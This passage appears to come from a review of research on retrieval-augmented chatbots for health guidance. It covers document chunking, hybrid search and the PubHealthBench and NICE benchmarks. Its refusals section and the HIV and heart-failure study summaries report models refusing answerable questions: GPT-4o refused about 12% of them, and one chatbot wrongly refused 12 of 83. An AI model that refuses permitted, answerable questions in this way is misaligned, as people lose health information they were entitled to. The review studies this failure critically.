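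Two doctors rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 3. A 3 meant the answer agreed with standard references, a 2 meant it mixed correct and incorrect elements, and a 1 meant it conflicted with accepted practice. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
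| Baseline ("fixed-size") | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 4 of 30 (13%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Clustering by meaning | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Single-statement | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Similarity-based with headers | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

The paper's abstract reports 87% accuracy for the best system and 50% for the baseline, but those figures count partly wrong answers as accurate. Only half of the best system's answers were fully accurate, compared with 13% of the baseline's. The gap is still large, but a system that gets something wrong in half its answers is not ready for patients. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026), for example, cites the 87% and 50% figures as accuracy without mentioning that they include partly wrong answers.

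In the statistical tests on accuracy, only the winning method clearly beat the baseline (p = 0.001). The other two methods did not.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new boundaries and how much from the added headers. The winning method introduced both, and the team acknowledges that it never measured the headers' separate contribution. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Stankovic, 2026) offers a rough guide from outside medicine. On questions that require combining Wikipedia articles, faithfulness was 0.64 with fixed-length chunks, 0.78 with similarity-based chunks, and 0.83 when a model also added a short description to each similarity-based chunk. Added context therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total gain, though it could account for more or less in the Mayo system.

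The winning method may also have supplied more text. Its chunks could run to about 500 words, while the main description of the baseline gives a limit of 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. Five chunks could therefore contain up to 2,500 words with the winning method and about 850 with the baseline. The paper does not report the actual lengths.

The baseline is uncertain because the paper describes it in two ways. The main account describes recursive splitting with a limit of 1,000 characters. A later list of settings describes fixed windows of 250, 400 or 600 tokens, with the best of the three shown in the results. The paper also describes the headers in two ways, as written by a summarising model and as built from noun phrases by simple rules. The list adds a step that repairs cuts around words such as "until" and "unless", which could directly protect exceptions, but the main account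 does not mention it.

The other two methods did not get a fair test. Clustering divided the document into about six chunks and the system retrieved five of them, so the search left out only about one. For single-statement splitting, the model received one sentence at a time, so it could not have identified what "it" referred to in a sentence such as "Do not take it if you are pregnant". The team then packed the statements into chunks of up to 500 words, so the system did not retrieve single statements.

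The clustering result also casts doubt on the search scores. Picking five chunks out of six at random would find 83% of the relevant ones on average, more than the published recall of 75%.

The search scores may come from the doctors' ratings of the answers. The paper defines precision and recall by counting chunks, but the ratings reproduce the published figures. For the baseline, the doctors rated 24 of the 30 answers fully relevant and four fully accurate. If the four accurate answers count as hits, the other 20 relevant answers as false alarms, and the remaining six as misses, precision is 4/24, or 0.17, and recall is 4/10, or 0.40, which match the published figures.

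The same method reproduces the scores for clustering (9 hits, 18 false alarms and 3 misses) and, to within rounding, for single-statement splitting (10, 16 and 4). It also reproduces the scores for the winning method (14, 14 and 2) if one of its 15 accurate answers was not fully relevant. The paper does not say that the team calculated the scores this way, so this is an inference from the numbers. If the inference is right, a recall of 0.88 does not mean that the system found 88% of the relevant passages, and the study has no separate evidence that the search improved.

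The accuracy ratings also have weaknesses. The two doctors discussed their differences until they agreed, and the team did not calculate how often their ratings matched before discussion. The doctors judged the answers against the same textbooks that the system searched.

The experiment also cannot show whether poor splitting leads to refusals or to wrong answers. The prompt told the model to defer when uncertain, and the list of settings gives the non-response rate as an outcome, but the article's results do not include it. The experiment did find a large difference in answer quality between two ways of preparing one document for an old model. This difference justifies testing how documents are split, but it gives little reason to choose this particular method.

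### The study of CDC policy documents

*Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026) used policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its ten questions included how a city health department should reframe obesity to support policy action. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote the answers.

| System | Published average faithfulness |
|---|---|
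| Model without documents | 0.347 |
| Search that passes on the top 3 chunks | 0.621 |
| Search for 10 chunks, then a reranker that chooses 3 | 0.797 |

The paper names two splitting methods, recursive splitting and "token-based semantic splitting", but gives no separate results for them. The only stated difference between the last two systems is the reranker, so the study does not estimate the effect of splitting. Maharjan and Yadav did not test their conclusion that splitting remains a bottleneck for questions with several steps, though it may be true.

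The benefit of the reranker is also doubtful. The paper reports an average faithfulness of 0.797 for the system with the reranker, but the ten scores it lists average 0.70. The simpler system's relevance scores average 0.797, but the paper reports 0.70, so the two averages seem to have been swapped. With the correct figure, the reranker raised faithfulness by only 0.08.

All of that gain came from one question about laws on reporting infectious diseases, where the score rose from 0 to 0.80. On the other nine questions, both systems averaged 0.69. The reranker lowered the score on three of them.

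### The hepatitis C follow-up

In *From Guidelines to Real-Time Conversation*, Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) added a search step to their earlier hepatitis C experiment, described in the previous section. They again used GPT-4 Turbo and a hand-cleaned European guideline with its tables rewritten as lists. They compared three ways of splitting the guideline, each with nine different numbers of retrieved chunks. For each number of chunks, the model generated ten responses, and the team measured how similar the responses' embeddings were to those of answers written by specialists.

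| Method | Similarity to the specialists' answers |
|---|---|
| One sentence per chunk | 55 to 70% |
| Fixed-length, 512 tokens with an overlap of 100 | 60 to 78% |
| Paragraphs marked by hand | 81 to 90% |

Splitting by paragraph did best throughout. Its advantage over splitting by sentence may be due to the amount of text, since ten paragraphs contain much more than ten sentences. This is less likely to explain its advantage over fixed-length splitting, because a 512-token chunk is probably longer than most paragraphs.

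The test also favoured splitting by paragraph, because the team wrote each question to target information in one or more paragraphs of the guideline, and people marked the paragraph boundaries by hand. An agency that relies on automatic paragraph splitting might see a smaller benefit.

Similarity is also a poor test of safety, because an answer that names the right drug but omits a warning can closely resemble the full answer.

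Specialists did grade the answers in the next stage, but only those produced with paragraph splitting. Four guideline authors and four independent liver specialists each marked the answers to 15 questions. In a separate test, the model had to recommend treatments for 25 invented patients.

| What the model received | Accurate, according to guideline authors | Accurate, according to independent specialists | Fully correct treatment recommendations (median) |
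|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline text | 36.6% | 50% | 24% |
| Top 1 paragraph | 81.7% | 60% | 58% |
| Top 10 paragraphs | 91.7% | 93.3% | 76% |

The independent specialists' accuracy ratings were 33 percentage points higher with ten paragraphs than with one. The guideline authors' ratings rose by only 10 points, which was not statistically significant. One paragraph may often give the main recommendation while another contains an exception or a drug interaction. In the similarity test, scores improved mostly within the first ten chunks and then levelled off.

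### Whether elaborate splitting is worth the cost

Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared eight methods of splitting documents on 11 collections. They made three of these collections by merging all the documents in a collection into one. Each method had 48 hours per collection, and the table shows four that finished every collection. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the answers and also graded them on a scale from 1 to 5.

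| Method | Relevant chunk in the top 5 | Share of relevant chunks in the top 10 | Average answer grade | Average splitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length | 87.7% | 44.8% | 3.76 | Under 1 second |
| Recursive semantic | 89.4% | 53.8% | 3.86 | 4.9 minutes |
| Max-min, which adds similar sentences to a chunk | 85.8% | 41.7% | 3.61 | 2.4 minutes |
| Merging similar neighbouring sentences | 80.1% | 33.9% | 3.35 | 2.1 minutes |

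Fixed-length splitting came within two percentage points of the best of these methods at finding a relevant chunk, and within 0.1 on answer quality. The larger gap in the share of relevant chunks is harder to interpret because, when a collection did not mark the exact answer, the team counted every chunk of the right document as relevant. This penalises methods that make many small chunks.

Single-statement splitting ran out of time on five of the 11 collections. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a relevant chunk ranked in the top 5 for 85.1% of questions with single-statement splitting and 96.2% with fixed-length splitting.

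Zhou and colleagues found that the best way to split documents depends on the task. For finding a passage within one long book, letting a language model choose the boundaries worked best, scoring 0.595 on a ranking measure against 0.488 for paragraph splitting. For searching a collection of documents, simple methods did better than those guided by a language model. A health website is more like a collection, while a single guideline of several hundred pages is closer to a long book.

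Other studies found similar results. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) tested eight methods with three embedding models and found that methods that need more computation rarely gave consistent gains. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer, 2026) found in a small test on 13 university theses that clustering by meaning did worse than fixed-length and recursive splitting. The answer scores are unreliable because the automatic faithfulness score failed to compute in 44% of cases, but clustering also did worst on search, which was measured separately.

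Even tuning a whole system may bring only modest gains over a plain design. Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025), in *RAGSmith*, searched among 46,080 possible combinations of techniques, using questions on medicine and five other subjects. The best combinations they found beat a plain system by 3.8% on average.

Several studies favour more careful splitting. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 methods on texts from six fields, including health. Grouping paragraphs in pairs scored 0.459 on a ranking measure, while splitting by a fixed number of characters scored below 0.244. However, the fixed-length chunks were only 100 characters long, or about one sentence. The result is a good argument against tiny chunks, but it provides little evidence of how well fixed-length chunks of an ordinary size work.

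*Breaking It Down* (2025) also reports that similarity-based methods, here designed for a particular field, improved both search and answers. According to *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature*, one of these methods raised the mean reciprocal rank on a set of medical questions 24-fold. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so it cannot exceed 1. The method it was compared with must therefore have scored below about 0.04, so it almost never put a relevant result near the top.

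*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* compared splitting a large anaesthesia textbook by meaning with splitting it recursively. Retrieval succeeded for all ten test questions when the text was split by meaning and for eight when it was split recursively. A difference of two questions could easily be chance, but recursive splitting also left clipped phrases and remnants of page headers in the chunks.

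The studies that support simple splitting show that it usually finds the right place in the documents, but they don't show that it keeps the advice complete, which is important for health guidance. When Zhou and colleagues tested searches of a collection, they gave credit for finding the right document, whichever chunk matched. Śmigielski and colleagues counted a chunk as relevant if it overlapped the marked answer at all. Under either rule, the first Carrow fever chunk would count as a success even though it lacks the exception.

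Some of the problem may come from missing context rather than badly placed boundaries. In contextualised chunking, the embedding model reads the whole document before the software cuts it, so the numbers for a chunk where a drug appears only as "it" can still reflect the drug's name. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, Zhou and colleagues found that this raised the score for fixed-length splitting from 0.226 to 0.304. Sentence splitting scored 0.302 with the same technique, so its earlier advantage over fixed-length splitting disappeared. The technique improves only the search, because the language model still receives the chunk without the drug's name, whereas a heading trail supplies the missing words to both models.

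A test on European heart guidelines also found that context mattered more than smaller chunks. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory, then had GPT-4.1 mini check each claim against retrieved guideline text. They compared keeping each table of recommendations whole with giving each recommendation its own chunk. Over three runs, both versions caught 42 of the 59 distinct errors that a doctor had confirmed.

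With the smaller chunks, restricting the search to the right guideline and section raised the number to 47. The team knew the right section because it had written each question from one, but a real system would have to identify it. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs, since a single run caught only 36 to 41% of the errors.

The splitting method also affects how much work each revision creates, which matters for agencies that revise their guidance often. If an editor adds a sentence near the top of a page, fixed-length splitting moves every later boundary, and the system has to embed all those chunks again. When boundaries follow paragraphs, most chunks stay the same. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, switching to paragraph-first splitting cut the average work after a revision from 57% to 38% of the work needed to embed the whole new version.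 Recall in English was almost the same, at 96.7% for fixed-length splitting and 96.8% for recursive splitting.

Splitting documents by their structure can also keep the index small. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), this method produced 911 chunks, compared with 4,014 for fixed-length splitting and 10,685 for splitting by meaning, and had the fastest search.

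On this evidence, splitting at paragraphs or headings is a sensible default for health guidance. It requires few resources, makes updates easier, and is less likely to separate a rule from the exception that follows it. An agency that wants a more elaborate method should first show that it works better on its own documents. Neither the Mayo study nor the hepatitis C follow-up tested heading-based splitting with a heading trail, although GOV.UK Chat and the UKHSA researchers both use it.

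### Whether long prompts make splitting unnecessary

Language models can now accept very long prompts, so a team could give the model the whole guideline instead of splitting it, as in the first hepatitis C experiment. This would remove the risk of separating a rule from its exception, and it may be the simplest solution for a charity with a few leaflets.

Giving the model every document with each question does not work for a large corpus. The 20,488 UKHSA chunks would total about 3 million tokens if they averaged 150 each, and the model would have to process all of them for every question. GOV.UK is far larger. A system for either corpus still has to search for the right documents, and embedding models also have limits on the length of text they can process.

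*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) shows how much recall can drop when a system cuts off text beyond those limits. With one embedding model, recall at 5 was 57.9% when the system kept only the first 512 tokens of each text and 81.5% when it split the texts into overlapping chunks. Some newer embedding models can read about 8,000 tokens at once, so they would lose less text, but a single embedding for a long page still blends all the page's subjects.

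A second reply is that irrelevant text distracts the language model. Stankovic argues that badly organised information lowers performance even when a model accepts long prompts, but did not test this. Gomez-Cabello and colleagues report that longer prompts or longer answers made the output wordier without making it more accurate. However, they give no figures, and the model they tested, Gemini 1.0 Pro, is a poor guide to current models. In the hepatitis C follow-up, answers stopped improving after about ten chunks, which suggests that the extra text was unnecessary but doesn't show that it did harm.

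The two hepatitis C studies come closest to comparing whole documents with selected paragraphs on health guidance. Accuracy was 99% with the whole restructured guideline in the prompt, and 92 to 93% with the top 10 paragraphs. But the studies used different questions and graders, so the difference does not show that the long prompt was better. Both also used GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may handle long prompts differently.

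A team can also combine the two approaches by searching small chunks but giving the model the larger section around each match, which Shaukat and colleagues call parent-child chunking. For the flatmate's question, the search could match the sentence about the antibiotic, and the model would receive the full section, including the advice for pregnant readers. If an exception were on a different page, the search would still need to find that page too.

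## Benchmarks built on official guidance

Several of the medical experiments on cleaning and splitting documents used 30 questions or fewer, too few to detect small differences between systems. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with agreed answers) can contain thousands. Writing that many by hand takes too long, especially when the advice keeps changing, so researchers have language models write the questions from the guidance. Questions written this way are easier than many that people really ask.

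### How UKHSA built PubHealthBench

Harris and colleagues built the benchmark PubHealthBench from the GOV.UK guidance described in the first section. They converted the PDFs page by page with GPT-4o mini, giving it each page's image, the extracted text and the headings that applied to it. They then split the 1,150 documents at their headings into 20,488 chunks and kept the 7,946 that contained a public health recommendation and were no longer than about 2,000 words.

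Llama 3.3 70B wrote two multiple-choice questions for each chunk, with one correct answer and six wrong ones. Its prompt included the neighbouring chunks for context and required each question to make sense alone by naming the disease, the group of people and the place. For the Carrow fever passage, a question might be how soon after the ill person's first symptoms an adult in the same home should take the preventive antibiotic, with "within 48 hours" and six other time limits as the options.

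This produced 15,666 usable questions. The team discarded about 8% that an older Llama model flagged as possibly faulty, and removed questions about withdrawn guidance. They also held back about 4,000 questions from PDFs, which tend to be long and would otherwise have dominated the test. The final benchmark has 8,090 questions from 687 documents, and 7,929 of those questions form the main test.

Experts reviewed a random sample of 800 questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, usually because a "wrong" option was as good as the marked answer. A model that guesses between two equally good options will get about half of these questions right, so the team estimated the highest achievable score at about 97%.

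### Scores without retrieval

The team first tested 24 models without giving them any documents. GPT-4.5 scored highest on the full multiple-choice test, with 92.5%. Five colleagues who were not public health specialists scored 88% on 600 of the questions, using a search engine but no AI tools and spending about two minutes on each.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the multiple-choice test now has little room left to separate good models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 19 medical benchmarks that software can mark. PubHealthBench was the easiest, with an average score of 83.1%, even though the average includes many small models.

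The models did much worse when Harris and colleagues gave them 760 of the reviewed questions without the answer options. A model judge compared each reply with the correct answer and six relevant chunks of guidance. It had to fail any reply that omitted a key detail or added one that the chunks did not contain. The best model, o1, scored 74%, while GPT-4.5 scored 59%. Phi-4 14B fell from 87% on multiple choice to 39%.

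The main faults were omitting points from the guidance and contradicting it. Some of o1's most worrying mistakes concerned when to start or stop something. Asked how long a care home should keep up extra checks after a scabies outbreak, it answered four weeks instead of the 12 in the guidance. For a flu patient whose infection might be resistant to the drug zanamivir, it advised stopping the drug, whereas the guidance is to continue it and arrange urgent tests. Both replies were fluent and attributed the advice to UKHSA, so a reader would have no reason to doubt them.

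### Finding the right chunk

In July 2026, Feldman and colleagues published a follow-up in which models could search the guidance before answering the same 7,929 questions. The index held 5,358 chunks. At the original collection's average number of chunks per document, 687 documents would have produced about 12,000, so the index may have left out much of the background text that a real system has to search.

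The team tested eight embedding models and two keyword methods, TF-IDF and BM25, which both give more weight to rare words. They also merged the embedding and keyword rankings using reciprocal rank fusion, the formula from the first section, in which α is the weight given to the embeddings. The formula's constant of 60 comes from earlier research on the method.

The 60 makes the differences between high ranks small. First place in a ranking is worth 1/61 and twelfth place 1/72, which is only 15% less. A chunk that does fairly well in both rankings can therefore beat one that comes first in only one of them. The weight α still matters, and its best value ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the embedding model. The following example uses the flatmate's question about Carrow fever and assumes that all other chunks score lower.

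| Chunk | Rank by embeddings | Rank by keywords | Score at α = 0.55 | Score at α = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrow fever and school attendance | 5 | 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0155 |
| Carrow fever antibiotic for adults (the needed chunk) | 12 | 1 | 0.0150 | 0.0144 |
| General advice on fever | 3 | 40 | 0.0132 | 0.0147 |
| Side effects of antibiotics | 1 | 60 | 0.0128 | 0.0148 |

The needed chunk ranks second when the weight α is 0.55 but fourth when it is 0.80, so a system that passes on only the top three chunks would miss it at the higher weight. Copying α from another project could therefore be enough to cause unnecessary refusals.

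In the real test, hybrid retrieval beat embeddings alone for every embedding model.

| Embedding model | Needed chunk ranked first: embeddings alone | Needed chunk ranked first: hybrid | Recall at 10: embeddings alone | Recall at 10: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 76% | 80% | 98% | 99% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 68% | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| ModernBERT-base | 63% | 74% | 95% | 98% |
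| MedCPT | 24% | 64% | 63% | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 27% | 63% | 69% | 93% |

ModernBERT-base is about one-fiftieth the size of NV-Embed-v2, but with keywords added, its recall at 10 came within a point of the larger model's. A charity that cannot afford to run a large model may therefore lose little recall by using the smaller one.

The gains for the two weakest models are less impressive than they look, because BM25 alone put the needed chunk first for 65% of questions, slightly more often than either of their hybrids. Keyword matching probably accounts for most of those hybrids' performance. MedCPT's poor result also shows that medical training does not guarantee good search. However, the team lists only MedCPT's query encoder, which is made for questions, and the model might do better when paired with its document encoder.

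Feldman and colleagues chose the best weight for each model using the same questions on which they reported the results. This overstates the hybrids' performance, but probably only slightly, because there were nearly 8,000 questions and only ten weights to choose from.

Recall fell only modestly as the chunk needed to answer a question got longer, but chunks beyond 700 to 800 words ranked first much less often, probably because their embeddings blend several subjects. The team tried searching short summaries in place of the longest chunks, while still giving the language model the full text. This made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it.

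The researchers compared chunks whose lengths depended on where the headings fell, though, rather than splitting the same text into different lengths. Long sections may also be more technical or contain more lists, so cutting a 1,000-word section in half might not make it easier to find. The result is a good reason for an agency to check its longest chunks, but it does not establish a length limit.

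The wording of the questions probably raised all the search scores. Llama had to name the disease and the group of people in each question, which gives the search plenty to match. A worried person might leave out both and ask only, "Do I need to take anything?"

### Multiple-choice answers with retrieval

Retrieval raised the score of every model previously tested without it. The table shows each model's best score with retrieved chunks beside its earlier score without them.

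| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (wrote the questions) | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 86.1% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.7% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, did better with retrieval than GPT-4.5 did without it. Most models did best with three or five retrieved chunks. Five chunks included the needed one for at least about 95% of questions, and adding more mostly added irrelevant text.

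Several of these scores are above the 97% that Harris and colleagues estimated as the maximum, probably because a model given the source chunk can choose the option that repeats its wording, even if another option is equally correct. If so, the highest scores partly measure how well a model matches phrases.

Models also answered many questions correctly when the search had missed the needed chunk. Feldman and colleagues plot the difference in accuracy with and without that chunk but do not give the figures. For some models, a minimum accuracy without the chunk can be calculated. They report that even with a single chunk in the prompt, models passed 92.5%, the best score without retrieval, though Gemma 3 1B cannot have done so. With the best search method, that chunk was the needed one for 80% of questions. Even if a model answered all of those correctly, it must have gained at least 12.5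 of the remaining 20 percentage points, which means answering about 63% of the questions correctly without the needed chunk. Random guessing among seven options would give 14%.

Some of these correct answers must have come from the models' memory, and others from chunks that happened to contain the same advice. Models can also improve their scores by ruling out implausible options without knowing the answer. Feldman and colleagues cite research by Singh and colleagues in which models shown only the options, without the question, scored 6.7% above chance on average.

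Finding the needed chunk improved accuracy the most, and ranking it first added a smaller gain. Larger models were less affected when the chunk ranked low, so an agency using a small model has more reason to invest in its search.

### Free answers with retrieval

The free-answer test is closer to real use because a person using a health chatbot gets no answer options. Feldman and colleagues gave the models the top 15 chunks, up to 10,000 tokens in total, for each of the 760 reviewed questions. A model judge then marked each answer on several separate criteria, including completeness and faithfulness.

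Roughly 88 to 97% of the medium and large models' answers passed for completeness and clarity. Far fewer passed for faithfulness, with 64% for the best model and about half to two-thirds for other large models.

The judge compared each answer only with the chunk used to write the question, although the model had received up to 15 chunks. A correct answer to the Carrow fever question would therefore fail if it added advice on washing bedding from another official page. So the score does not mean that a third of the best model's answers contained invented information. It would be higher if the judge had counted all the supplied passages as support, but the study doesn't show by how much.

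Some of the extra material could still harm people, for example if a model combines the adult dose from one chunk with a time limit for children from another. Extra advice also lengthens the answer, so a reader may miss the important sentence.

Faithfulness fell sharply when the needed chunk ranked lower, while completeness fell only slightly. The team attributes this to models relying more on the chunks that come first, so they pick up unrelated advice before they reach the part that answers the question. The kind of question could also be the cause, because a chunk tends to rank low when many others resemble it, and those others contain the advice a model is most likely to add by mistake. Shuffling the same 15 chunks would separate the two explanations, but the team did not do this.

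These results cannot be compared directly with the 74% that o1 scored without retrieval, because that test gave one overall mark, used a different judge, and allowed additions that appeared in any of six chunks.

### A system for NICE guidelines

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for doctors' guidance. They used 300 guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which average 9,611 words. Their system split the guidelines at headings, divided sections of more than 600 tokens, and merged those under 200 with their neighbours, producing 10,195 chunks.

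GPT-4.1 nano wrote one question for each chunk, except those from boilerplate sections such as "Committee members". These chunks stayed in the index, so the search could still return them. The team set aside 15% of the questions for tuning and used the other 7,901 for the test.

| Search method | Needed chunk ranked first | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings alone (Voyage-3-Large) | 71.8% | 98.5% |
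| Hybrid of the two | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Hybrid with a reranker | 81.0% | 99.1% |

On the NICE guidelines, adding keyword search to embeddings slightly lowered the share of questions for which the needed chunk came first, but slightly raised recall at 10. At UKHSA, it had raised both measures for every embedding model. Merging the rankings may have pushed some good results down on the NICE guidelines because keyword search was far worse than embeddings on them, whereas at UKHSA it was nearly as good. Hybrid retrieval is therefore worth testing on each corpus, especially when the embedding model is already strong.

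The reranker made a larger difference, raising the share of needed chunks ranked first by 11 percentage points. It reads the question and each candidate chunk together, which is more accurate than comparing separate embeddings but slower, so the team applied it only to the top 15 chunks. When the search ranked a needed chunk badly, the cause was usually a vague question, which suggests that results would be worse with the public's questions.

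To test the answers, the team prepared 70 questions by hand and gave each model the top ten chunks for each one. A model judge measured the share of claims in the answers that the guideline text supported.

| Model | Faithfulness without retrieval | Faithfulness with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |

Even a true statement from memory counts as unsupported if the guideline passage doesn't contain it, so the low scores without retrieval don't mean that most of o4-mini's claims were false. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3% when it could search NICE's website instead of the team's index. An ordinary web search thus brought most of the benefit, and an agency could use one as a baseline before building its own index.

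The 99.5% here and the 64% in the UKHSA test are compatible because the two teams counted differently. Lewis and colleagues averaged the share of supported claims, while the UKHSA judge failed any answer with an unsupported claim. If each answer makes ten claims and each claim has a 96% chance of being supported, only 66% of answers will have all ten supported (0.96¹⁰).

This does not explain the whole gap, since at 99.5% per claim about 95% of such answers would still pass. The choice of reference text also matters. The NICE judge checked claims against all the text the model had received, not a single chunk. The NICE prompt was also stricter. It prohibited the use of any information from outside the supplied text, whereas the UKHSA prompt only instructed the model to use that text. No study has yet tested the two prompts on the same questions, which would be an easy way to find out how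 much of the problem an instruction can fix.

Some answers were unsafe despite the models' high faithfulness scores. Seven clinicians reviewed the answers to the same 70 questions. On average, each judged three of o4-mini's answers and one of GPT-4.1's unsafe, although o4-mini had the slightly higher faithfulness score. The unsafe answers mostly left out details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, and a faithfulness score does not detect omissions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that models without a reasoning step may follow the supplied text better, but a difference of two answers between two models is too little evidence for that.

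### Where retrieval helped less or did harm

In the UKHSA and NICE tests, every question came from a chunk in the index, so a good search could almost always find the answer. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) instead used 449 existing multiple-choice questions from an American College of Cardiology self-assessment course. They gave 14 models access to 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents. The system split these into 500-token chunks and retrieved up to 15 of them for each question.

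| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% |

No model got worse with retrieval, but the gains for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. The weakest models gained most. Part of Llama 3.1 8B's improvement had little to do with medical knowledge, because its tendency to choose option A regardless of the question disappeared when it was given retrieved text.

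With retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.5% on this cardiology test and 97.9% on PubHealthBench. The scores differ partly because the cardiology questions require more reasoning about patients and the two systems split and searched their documents differently. Nobody had checked whether the cardiology documents contained each answer, which probably also contributed to the gap. An agency should expect results between the two, since the public's questions, like the cardiology ones, do not come from its documents.

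Strong models may gain less from retrieval because they already know much of what it supplies. DeepSeek R1 still got 12% of the questions wrong with the guidelines available. The study does not show whether those errors occurred because the search missed the relevant text or because the model misapplied it. The guidelines dated from 2012 to 2024, and newer guidance may have replaced some of the older advice.

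Retrieval can also make answers worse. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines. The questions were open-ended and ranged from basic facts to complex patient cases. Both models scored slightly lower with the excerpts, partly because they sometimes declined to answer when the excerpts lacked the information, even though the prompt told them to point out the gap and then answer using their best medical judgment.

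Extra search steps can also do harm. In February 2026, Zhang, Phan and colleagues tested a system for patients and carers, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, and pages from a Canadian website on heart failure. The best search method found the right page for about 93% of the questions. The team then tried a second search that picked out the most relevant sentences from those pages, to shorten the text given to the model.

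This second search kept only about 73% of the sentences needed for the answers. For straightforward factual questions, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the system's reply fell from 75% to 63%. This is a crude measure of quality, but a drop is expected when a system discards over a quarter of the text it needs. The study did not test the model without retrieval, so it cannot show whether retrieval as a whole helped.

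### Refusals

PubHealthBench counts refusals as wrong, which discourages models from admitting uncertainty, since a random guess among the seven options is right 14% of the time. On the reviewed multiple-choice questions without retrieval, GPT-4o was right in 91.8% of the answers it gave, but its official score was 80.7%, which implies that it refused about 12% of the questions. It therefore ranked below Phi-4 4B, a far smaller model that answered every question and scored 81.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 5%, and nearly all the other models refused none.

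An agency that chooses a model by its benchmark score could end up with one that guesses. For a health service, a model that refuses 12% of questions and answers 92% of the rest correctly may be better than one that answers every question and gets almost a fifth wrong. The right choice depends on what happens after a refusal, such as whether the person can call a nurse.

Every question in the UKHSA and NICE tests has an answer in the corpus, so these benchmarks cannot measure whether a system correctly refuses when the corpus has no answer. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Lewis and colleagues gave their system a set reply for when it found no relevant guideline, but did not test whether it used that reply correctly.

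The same property makes the benchmarks well suited to counting unneeded refusals, because every "I don't know" must be one. Researchers could also check whether the search or the model caused each refusal. Neither team behind the two largest benchmarks of this kind published such a count for its retrieval system, although unneeded refusals are one of the main failures of health chatbots.

The heart failure study did count refusals, on a much smaller scale. Of its 109 questions, 83 should have received an answer, in some cases with advice to consult a professional. The other 26 were outside the website's scope or too risky to answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted the questions into these types before any search. It correctly refused all 26, but it also wrongly refused 12 of the 83 (14%).

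Many of these unnecessary refusals concerned medicines. A person might ask whether to take a common type of heart drug with food, or what to do about dizziness while taking it. The website covered both points, but the system never searched for them, so better cleaning, splitting or retrieval could not have prevented these refusals.

The prompt for writing answers may also have caused refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that when they added example answers to the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo often declined to reply, while GPT-4-Turbo answered most questions. But their paper also states that the examples improved results, which contradicts this account. If the first account is right, switching to a newer model can prevent some unneeded refusals without any change to the documents.

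The perfect score on the 26 questions is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model made its decision from the question alone, so it could identify a request for a personal prescription as risky. The test did not show whether it would detect when the retrieved text did not answer an ordinary-looking question.

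## Tests in which the retrieved text lacks the answer

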